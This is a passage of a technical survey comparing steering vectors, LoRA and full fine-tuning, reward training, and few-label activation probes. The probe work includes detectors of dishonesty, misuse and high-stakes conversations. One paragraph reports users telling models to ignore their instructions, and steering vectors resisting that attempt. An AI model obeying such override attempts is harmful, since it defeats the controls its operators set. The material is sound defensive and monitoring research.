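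The procedure treats each direction as a detector for tags. It predicts that a tag applies to a post if the share of the post's tokens at which the direction is active exceeds a threshold. It then compares these predictions with the actual tags, using an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag is. It excludes tags with fewer than 50 posts and directions that are unlikely to affect the output according to a separate score, and keeps the 50 best matches on each forum.

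To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen fix the activity of the chosen direction at a value $\alpha$ for every token. If its normal activity is $z$ and its direction in the dictionary is $d$, the activation changes to

$$h + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

So this is also steering along one direction, with the strength reduced wherever the concept is already present.

With the new labels, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench but remained below prompting. Their original score on the 9B model was less than a third of LoRA's. However, AxBench starts with a given concept and tests methods for producing it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the concepts for which they found a well-matched direction, so a person who needs one particular behavior may find no match. They also use more labels, with at least 50 tagged posts per concept and many more untagged ones. Choosing the steering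 strength takes 20 graded answers at each of 20 values, or 400 per concept, compared with 70 in AxBench.

### From steering vectors to weight edits

A steering vector can also guide changes to the weights without further training. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) sort the model's own responses by whether they show the target behavior. The difference of means between the two groups gives each layer one vector $v$ for the attention step and another for the feed-forward block. They then edit individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons.

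Let $W$ be the matrix with which one of these components writes its output, and let $\hat v$ be $v$ rescaled to length 1. The edit is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,k^{\top}, \qquad k = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v\rVert}$$

For an input $h$, the number $k \cdot h$ is proportional to how far the component's original output $Wh$ extends along $v$. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens a contribution the component was already making, and leaves the part of the output perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount whether or not any component was producing the behavior.

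The size of each edit depends on $g$, the cosine between $v$ and the component's average output:

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - t,\, 0)}{s}$$

Suppose the threshold $t$ and the scale $s$ are both 0.1. A component with $g = 0.3$ gets $\lambda = 2$, one with $g = -0.2$ gets $\lambda = -1$, and one with $g = 0.05$ is unchanged. Most components have little to do with any one behavior, so the threshold keeps them from being changed.

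Sun and colleagues compared the edited models with steered models at the same level of general performance. The edits outperformed the strongest steering method by 17.2 percent on safety and 9.8 percent on truthfulness, and shortened the model's reasoning by a further 12.2 percent. With the same labeled responses, intervening on selected components can therefore improve a model more than shifting the whole activation.

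The result also narrows the distinction between steering and fine-tuning. Each edit Steer2Edit makes has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update, and Adila and colleagues describe steering as a rank-1 LoRA update restricted to a single direction. LoRA has to learn from completions which matrices to change and in which directions. Steer2Edit calculates both from the difference of means, so it has far less to learn when data is scarce. Like any method based on a difference of means, it should be vulnerable to errors in $v$, which carry over into every edit.

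### Personality, format and forbidden topics

AxBench measures only whether a model can bring up a topic. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three personality traits (malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up), with up to 1,000 successful example responses for each. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted model's, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait on a scale of 0 to 100.

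| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector imitating the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Fixed vector imitating the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength imitating the prompt, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

A personality trait affects a whole response, so varying the steering strength adds little once the vectors act at every layer. The difference of means again did badly, even with roughly ten times as many examples as in AxBench. More examples of the same kind would probably not have fixed this, because the problem seems to be the method's error floor. A vector of the same form did much better when trained with a different objective.

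Instructions about format, such as writing an answer in a certain number of sections, gave a different result. The next table shows the percentage of answers that followed these instructions. The steered models learned from response text, which worked better than imitation for most of these tasks.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
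| Fixed vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting and varying strength, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

A fixed vector at one layer had almost no effect on three of the four models. Heyman and Vandeputte did not tune its strength in this test, but they did no such tuning for the versions with varying strength either. Following a format requires doing particular things at particular points in a response, much like the two-language translation task on which CLAS did much better than a fixed vector. Some of the instructions also contain a number, and a single vector can't distinguish two sections from three. Without those instructions, steering with a varying strength at all layers beat prompting on three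 of the four models.

These two tests include no fine-tuned models. The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from the 10-completion experiments, where LoRA did far better than a fixed vector at translation and far worse at technical vocabulary. A fixed vector therefore seems a reasonable substitute for fine-tuning when the goal is a general tone or attitude, but a poor one when the response needs a definite structure.

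In the last row of the format table, steering and prompting together did much better than either alone, which also bears on the 2023 dispute. Panickssery and colleagues found something similar when they tested Llama 2 13B Chat on multiple-choice questions. Steering alone had more effect than a system prompt for four of the seven behaviors, and the combination had the most effect for five. Someone who can write a good prompt can use a steering vector as well, though the combination made the text slightly less coherent in the format test.

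Steering has its clearest advantage when a user tries to undo the control. Wu, Yu and colleagues reversed their RePS vectors to keep models from mentioning a concept. When requests were worded to draw out the concept but didn't challenge the model's instructions, a prompt prohibiting the concept worked better, scoring 1.30 on Gemma-3-12B against 1.04 for the vector. They then trained vectors for 20 simple rules and had users tell the model to ignore its instructions. The vector scored 0.87 on the same model, against 0.43 for a prompt placed before the user's message, and 0.73 against 0.28 on the 27B model. The larger models were better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore the earlier ones, but the user's message could not remove the vector.

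## Scaling studies of low-rank and full fine-tuning

With tens of thousands of labeled examples or more, the usual choice is between training a small add-on such as LoRA and retraining every weight. Scaling studies test both methods at many dataset sizes and fit curves to the results to estimate the size at which one overtakes the other. Many measure test loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct held-out text.

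### A scaling law for fine-tuning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained their own bilingual models, with 1 to 16 billion weights, and fine-tuned them for translation and summarization on up to 25 million examples. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, at rank 4 by default, and with prompt tuning, which trains 100 vectors placed in front of the input as if they were words. For each method and task, the test loss roughly followed

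$$L = \frac{A}{X^{p}\,D^{q}} + E$$

$X$ is the number of weights in the model, $D$ is the number of examples, and $A$, $p$, $q$ and $E$ are fitted constants. For English-Chinese translation, $q$ was 0.14 for full fine-tuning and 0.025 for LoRA. Doubling the data therefore cuts the first term by 9 percent with full fine-tuning and by less than 2 percent with LoRA. Under the $1/n$ law from the theory section, doubling the data would cut that term in half.

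With a 1-billion-weight model, the published constants for this task give

$$L_{\text{full}} = 1.00 + \frac{2.87}{D^{0.14}}, \qquad L_{\text{LoRA}} = 0.73 + \frac{1.07}{D^{0.025}}$$

| Examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.79 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| 200,000 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

The curves cross near 200,000 examples. Full fine-tuning overtakes prompt tuning slightly earlier, near 175,000.

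The crossover estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude. On this task, Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA on at most 100,000 examples and ran full fine-tuning on at least a million, so the estimate falls in a range where they tested neither. They also fitted a version of the law that uses the amount of pretraining data in place of model size, and it puts the crossover near 40,000 examples. The constant $E$ is also not a real error floor. It is lower for LoRA, so under the formula LoRA would overtake full fine-tuning again at around $10^{24}$ examples, far more text than exists.

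The crossover also depends heavily on the task and the model. For English-German translation, LoRA has the lower loss at every dataset size when calculated with the rounded constants. For summarization, full fine-tuning overtakes LoRA at around 100 examples, though the smallest dataset in the study had 8,000. LoRA does comparatively better on larger models. On English-Chinese translation, the crossover moves from 200,000 examples for a model with 1 billion weights to about 6 million for one with 4 billion, and for 8 billion the curves no longer cross. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a crossover measured on one task hardly carries over to another. As a rule of thumb, they recommend LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning for millions.

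### Learning less and forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) tested LoRA's limits on programming and mathematics. The study trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and, separately, on questions with written answers, with 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. It searched for the best learning rate for each method, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table shows the best scores, in percent, on a test of writing short programs and a test of grade-school math.

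| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Math, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Math, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 |

On raw text, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the data grew. With 20 billion tokens of code, it did about as well as full fine-tuning with 4 billion. LoRA caught up when trained on questions and answers, but for code it needed a high rank. After four passes through the data, it scored 35.8 at rank 16 and 41.7 at rank 64.

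Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of everyday reasoning and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5 percent and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7 percent. After training on mathematics, accuracy fell by about the same amount with both methods.

Rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from the programming answers and still forgot less, so learning less doesn't explain the difference there. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA forgot less when the models fit the new task equally well, except at high learning rates, where it forgot more. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), models trained with ordinary LoRA still lost much of their earlier ability, and penalizing departures from the original weights preserved about 4 points of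 it.

### Adapter capacity and dataset size

Later work revised the claim that LoRA learns less. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* set out the conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The company trained Llama and Qwen models on a general instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with the best learning rate for each rank. High-rank LoRA followed nearly the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank runs departed from that curve, the lowest ranks first, and improved more slowly from then on.

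Thinking Machines attributes this to capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. To memorize a text, a model needs roughly as many bits of capacity as its total loss on the first pass through the text, which is about 1 bit per token for typical training data. These two figures can be used to estimate how many 200-token completions would fill a low-rank adapter for Llama-3.1-8B.

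| Add-on | Trained numbers | Capacity in bits | Completions to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 8,192 | 40 |
| Steering vector at each of 32 layers | 131,072 | 262,144 | 1,300 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 3 million | 6 million | 30,000 |
| LoRA, rank 256, all matrices | 700 million | 1.4 billion | 7 million |

The real limits are probably higher, because a model can learn from its training data without memorizing it. The 2-bit figure comes from long training on synthetic facts and may not hold for a steering vector. Still, rank hardly matters with a few hundred completions because, as the table shows, even rank-1 LoRA can store far more information than they contain.

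Adapter capacity accounts for some of the older results. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B can hold about 1.3 billion bits, and Biderman and colleagues trained it on 20 billion tokens of raw text, so it had to fall behind full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from raising the rank from 4 to 128. At rank 4, their smallest model had about 1.9 million trainable parameters, which can hold 3.8 million bits. Their 100,000 translation examples contained about 3 million tokens, assuming 30 tokens per sentence, so a higher rank had little to add.

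The weak result for rank 64 on programming answers is harder to explain, because its 160 million trained parameters could hold about four times the dataset's 73 million tokens. Thinking Machines compared losses, while Biderman and colleagues ran the programs their models wrote, and a small difference in loss may greatly affect whether a program works. The type of data probably matters too, since Biderman and colleagues found that low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a general mixture of instructions.

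*Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication by mlsquare, trained Qwen3-4B on only 6,400 examples and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning. LoRA may still perform slightly worse on other tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. That study repeated each comparison with 10 to 20 random seeds and kept separate data for choosing the final model, whereas earlier reports of equal performance had often used the same data to choose the model and measure its performance.

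### Learning rate, batch size and layers

LoRA matches full fine-tuning only with suitable settings, the most important of which is the learning rate. In tests on 14 models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times that for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 updates, the ratio was closer to 15. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ have almost no effect until $B$ has grown, and a short run needs a higher rate to overcome this slow start. The slow start probably also hurt LoRA's performance in the 10-completion experiments.

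The tenfold ratio may be an artifact of how people scale LoRA. Most software multiplies $BA$ by a constant divided by the rank. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that this multiplier is usually too small and that a high learning rate merely compensates for it. It also finds that dividing by the rank is the wrong adjustment. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the division shrinks the update as the rank grows, so an experiment that raises only the rank can hide the benefit of a higher rank. Biderman and colleagues avoided this by raising the constant in proportion to the rank, which they found crucial at high ranks.

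Large batches can also hurt LoRA. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's loss rose faster with batch size than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference may not matter in practice. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) disputes the general advice to keep batches small, finding that larger batches do no harm up to an optimal size. It also reports that some published improvements on LoRA came from batch sizes that happened to suit the new variants.

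The choice of layers matters more than the number of trained parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared LoRA on the attention matrices at rank 256 with LoRA on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128. Both versions had about 250 million trained parameters, but the attention version did clearly worse. Adding LoRA on the attention matrices to the feed-forward version did not improve results further. This adds to the doubts about the comparison by Luo and colleagues, which applied LoRA only to attention matrices.

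When LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally, LoRA takes less compute. For a matrix with $N$ rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back, and $N^2$ to work out how to change the matrix. LoRA at rank $r$ skips the last step but adds $6Nr$ multiplications for its two thin matrices. Its total is $2N^2 + 6Nr$, which at low rank is slightly over two thirds as many as full fine-tuning.

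### Why a reward carries less information

All of these comparisons used written text. A model can also learn from rewards on its own answers. In the common method GRPO, it attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. If attempt $i$ gets reward $R_i$, training makes its tokens more probable in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and less probable if $A_i$ is negative. Suppose one of four attempts is right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right attempt gets $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all four are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

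A completion of 200 tokens carries about 200 bits, but a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one. The model wrote the attempt itself, so only the reward tells it anything about the task. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, its reward carries

$$H(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits on average. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.47 at 90 percent, 0.08 at 1 percent, and none at zero. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. The rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, and rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million trained numbers. As this count suggests, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

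When a model is trained on rewards, full fine-tuning does not necessarily overtake LoRA as the dataset grows. Even a rank-1 LoRA would start to run short of capacity only after millions of attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce the result.

In training with rewards, a label can be a known answer to a problem or a person's grade for a single attempt. The 10,000 problems needed 10,000 known answers, and the program used each answer to grade 32 attempts. If people had graded the attempts instead, the same training would have needed 320,000 labels.

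### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

Very small add-ons test the capacity argument directly. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which adds a tightly restricted update to a weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + U S M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

$U$, $S$ and $V$ come from the strongest directions of $W_0$, and the small matrices $P_i$ are random. All of these stay fixed. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

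They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 grade-school math problems, once with rewards and once on written solutions. The untrained model scored 76 percent.

| Trained numbers | Rewards | Written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. A written solution contains both the features that make it correct and incidental choices of wording, and the training objective requires the model to imitate both. When the model is trained with rewards instead, the features that lead to correct answers add up over many attempts, while the incidental ones cancel out. Training on written solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. However, the model hadn't written these solutions itself, and Morris and colleagues note that training on its own outputs might produce different results.

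Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so the knowledge was presumably in the model already, and training changed how the model used it, for example by making its answers longer. Part of the improvement may come from a low starting point. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 numbers raised the model's score on a harder math test from 64.6 to 74.6 percent. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested the same model on the same problems with different prompts and answer limits, and even ordinary LoRA improved it by only 2.9 points.

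Kulkarni and colleagues then tried TinyLoRA on ten models. On the same harder test, the base Qwen2.5-7B, without instruction training, gained 6.9 points with 4 trained parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with rank-32 LoRA, which trains 81 million. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to 4 trained parameters. Morris and colleagues had also found that Llama needs about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen, and they suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

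With so few numbers, training doesn't need gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues tried different values, counted correct answers, and used a statistical model to choose the next values. With 4 numbers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO. The procedure resembles choosing a steering strength by grading outputs, except that it searches over several numbers at once.

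Small add-ons also make it possible to guarantee performance on new problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for this purpose. In a textbook version of such a guarantee, if the trained numbers take up $K$ bits and training uses $n$ independent problems, then with 95 percent confidence the accuracy on new problems is lower than on the training problems by at most

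$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each make $K = 208$. With 7,500 problems, the drop is at most 10 points. With 100 problems, the limit is 86 points, which is almost useless. For rank-1 LoRA, the limit exceeds 100 points even with 7,500 problems.

### Steering vectors trained by reward

Rewards carry little information, so a steering vector may also be able to store what a model learns from them. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used rewards to train one fixed vector per layer. On standard math benchmarks, the steered models matched models fully fine-tuned with rewards. The paper tested few training settings, and other tasks may need more capacity than the vectors have. For math, though, the lower error floor predicted for full fine-tuning made little difference.

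*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) examined what such vectors do. The vector at the last layer acts mostly on the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector one layer earlier favors words that describe a process and symbols that structure a text. These effects support the view that reward training brings out a way of working the model already has. The vectors also worked in other models of the same family.

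### When more rank makes training fail

Even an adapter that is large enough by the capacity argument may not train successfully. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 5,399 hard math problems, varying only LoRA's rank.

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

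Full fine-tuning scored 77.3 percent in the same setup, though its results varied by several points between random seeds. Larger batches and more attempts per problem didn't prevent the highest ranks from failing. With larger batches, rank 64 also failed with both random seeds tested.

Thinking Machines trained the same model at rank 128 without such a failure, but it chose the learning rate separately for each configuration. Kazakov and Javat kept the learning rate fixed across ranks and made one pass through the data. They acknowledge that tuning each rank could move the point of failure. Their result therefore suggests that raising the rank under a fixed recipe is risky. It doesn't contradict the finding that low ranks suffice, since rank 1 did as well as any other rank.

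A low rank may not be enough outside mathematics. Kazakov and Javat measured 11.8 percent for rank-8 LoRA and 19.1 percent for full fine-tuning on logic puzzles, but they used only one seed and the same fixed recipe.

Kazakov and Javat found that Llama-3.1-8B scored below 4 percent on the hard math problems with every add-on they tried. They suggest that its pretraining, on fewer than half as many tokens as Qwen3-8B's, left it less suited to these methods. A simpler explanation is that it almost never solved a problem, so its rewards carried almost no information. Thinking Machines had trained the same model successfully on easier problems. If a model almost never shows a behavior, training probably needs to start with written completions, however many checkable problems are available.

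## Controlled experiments on detection with few labels

A detector learns from examples labeled yes or no. Ordinary traffic supplies almost unlimited negatives, so positives are usually scarce. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show fairly well how many labels a linear probe needs. It is much less certain how many a fine-tuned classifier needs to outperform the probe, because very few researchers have trained both on the same data at several dataset sizes.

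### One to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied almost the same problem as that of the company with ten real cases of misuse. They trained 13 kinds of probe on 1 to 150 positive examples in two tasks. The first task was to distinguish spam emails from ordinary ones, using probes on Gemma-2-9B. The second was to detect, using probes on Llama-3.3-70B, when pressure from the prompt led the model to contradict its own answer to a neutral question.

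They trained each probe once with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and once with all the negatives they had: 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. They also tested the email probes on spam text messages. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five best probes. Recall is measured at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Test | Positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
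|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The estimation model from the theory section predicts this pattern. In that model, replacing the negatives in a balanced set with an unlimited supply halves the squared error of a difference of means, the same improvement as using a balanced set with twice the positives. In the worked example, unlimited negatives raise the AUC from 0.78 to 0.86 with one positive and from 0.990 to 0.999 with ten. With 50 positives, the improvement is too small to measure. The drop in recall on text messages suggests that the probes mostly learned from the extra emails what ordinary email looks like.

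Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam from 1 to 10 real examples. Doubling the spam examples this way added 0.026 to the AUC and 0.104 to recall, about as much as doubling the real examples. Ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made the probes worse on average, probably because many of the new emails were nearly alike. The probes that compare a text with the average of each class declined most, since repetitive examples shift the average directly.

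Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples. The trend held roughly across Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though on text messages probes on some smaller models beat those on larger ones.

These results are probably optimistic for misuse detection. Spam is an easy concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when asked. They used no positives for tuning, so the reported counts include all the positives used to build each probe. But they picked the five best probes by their test results, which someone with only ten positives couldn't do. They also didn't compare the probes with a fine-tuned classifier, so the study can't show how many labels fine-tuning needs to overtake them.

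### Harder tasks need thousands of labels

Many public safety datasets are as easy to classify as spam. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that a simple probe reaches a near-perfect AUC on some of them with 32 labels. They therefore built six harder datasets, each with up to a million labels, from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one message asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the other asks about stage money.

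They trained probes on 20 models with 32 to a million labels. For a model with $N$ billion weights and a probe with $D$ labels, the error (1 minus the AUC) roughly followed

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. It falls toward the floor $E(N)$ as labels are added, and is halfway there at $D = B/\sqrt{N}$. For large $D$, the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/D$, so this is the floor-plus-$a/n$ curve from the theory section, capped at 0.5. A larger model has a lower floor and a smaller slope.

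For judging whether factual statements are true, the published constants for the Qwen2.5 models are $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$. They give these AUCs for a probe that reads every layer:

| Model | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

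The formula is typically off from the measured values by about 0.03, and in one case by 0.115. The number of labels needed also varies between model families, with $B$ as low as 400 for the newer Qwen3.5. Even so, with a hundred labels this probe performs close to chance on a task where the wording does not reveal the label.

Using a larger model can reduce the number of labels needed. According to the formula, reaching an error of 0.13 takes 14,900 labels on the 7B model but only 7,230 on the 14B model. A company can benefit from this only if it can choose which model to read, so it doesn't help a company that must monitor the model it already runs.

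### Coverage and difficulty

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) investigated why some concepts need many more labels than others. The study covers three concepts: high-stakes situations (where a mistake could cause serious harm), replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models generated the training conversations from prompts describing the kinds of conversation in the tests. The table shows AUCs for probes on Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the four generating models.

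| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Follows instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Checkervarty fitted a curve to the results for each test set and used it to find the half-gain size, the number of examples needed to reach half of the total improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for the first two concepts and 164 for instruction following.

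A concept could need more data because each kind of conversation takes many examples to learn, which Checkervarty calls difficulty, or because examples of one kind help little in learning the others, which is poor coverage. Instruction following, for instance, can fail through an unjustified refusal, a contradiction of a supplied document, or an answer that ignores new information.

To separate difficulty from coverage, Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation at a time. When a probe was trained and tested on the same kind, the median half-gain size was 7 to 11 synthetic examples for all three concepts, so they were about equally difficult. The medians for real conversations show that coverage differed a great deal.

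| Concept | Mixed examples needed to match one of the right kind | Gain that remains without the right kind | AUC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Follows instruction | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

By Checkervarty's estimate, coverage explains 66 to 79 percent of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts. A team can measure it in advance. It lists the $K$ kinds of conversation that a concept includes, trains a probe on one kind, and takes its AUC, $T$, on the others. A mixed training set then needs about

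$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind. If the probe transfers perfectly, $R$ is 1. If it does no better than guessing on other kinds, $R$ is $K$. With six kinds and $T = 0.59$, the rule gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. For individual test sets it is rougher, coming within a factor of two on 12 of 14 with real conversations and on 8 of 13 with synthetic ones.

Ten real cases of one kind of misuse could therefore be enough to detect more of that kind, but not other kinds. If coverage is poor, an eleventh case helps most if it differs from the first ten.

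Adding synthetic data doesn't always bring probes up to the performance of those trained on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on synthetic data leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96. When the writers received only a general definition of instruction following, 590 examples gave an average AUC of 0.71, and for one writer the AUC fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. The experiments also used more labels than the table lists, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking the probes on 290 to 1,908 separate labeled conversations per concept.

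### Simple and complex probes

The trade-off between steering and fine-tuning also exists among probes. The simplest is the difference of means, which only averages. Logistic regression can learn to ignore directions that vary widely within both classes, but it needs data to find them. Both usually read a single activation, either the last token's or the average over all tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens matter:

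$$\text{score} = \sum_s a_s\,(v \cdot h_s), \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_s}}{\sum_t e^{q \cdot h_t}}$$

Here $h_s$ is the activation of token $s$, $v$ measures how strongly the token suggests the property, and $q$ sets the token's weight. The probe fits two vectors, $v$ and $q$, instead of one.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, varied the amount of training data for several probe designs. The probe that averages over tokens did best on small training sets. The attention probe, and a similar one that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, overtook it only once they had enough data. Even with all of the roughly 8,000 training examples, their lead was small.

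Wu and Wei located such a crossover by comparing logistic regression on the last token at one layer with a probe that reads every layer at every token. On a 7B model, the smaller probe has 3,584 weights and the larger one 100,352. For judging factual statements on Qwen2.5-32B, the larger probe overtook the smaller at 9,100 labels. Curves fitted only to smaller models had predicted 9,300.

The threshold of 10,000 labels does not carry over to other cases. Across all the sampled tasks and models, switching to the larger probe at that point selected the better probe, or one almost as good, only 68 percent of the time. Choosing by the fitted curves raised this to 82 percent.

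A probe's performance depends on which tokens it reads as well as on its size. The last-token probe consistently did poorly in tests by McKenzie and colleagues, which included long medical records and conversations with the evidence spread throughout. In short factual statements, the last token may already reflect all the relevant information.

The difference of means remains competitive when the training texts are well matched. It was among the best detectors in AxBench with 72 examples per class.

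### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions without labels, so a probe that fits weights for only a few relevant directions might suit small training sets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no datasets, from grammatical errors to front-page headlines. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 directions whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

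Comparing many methods on the test set would favor whichever one got lucky. They therefore imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. One practitioner could choose among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors and small neural networks. The other could also choose the autoencoder probes. They then repeated the comparison under three kinds of difficulty:

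- They reduced the training set to between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- They varied the share of positives from 5 to 95 percent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because this also spoils the validation data, they compared a single autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

Autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any training-set size, class balance or noise level, probably in part because choosing which autoencoder directions to use also takes labels. With few examples, some of the thousands of unrelated directions differ between the classes by chance, just as unrelated entries did for AUSteer.

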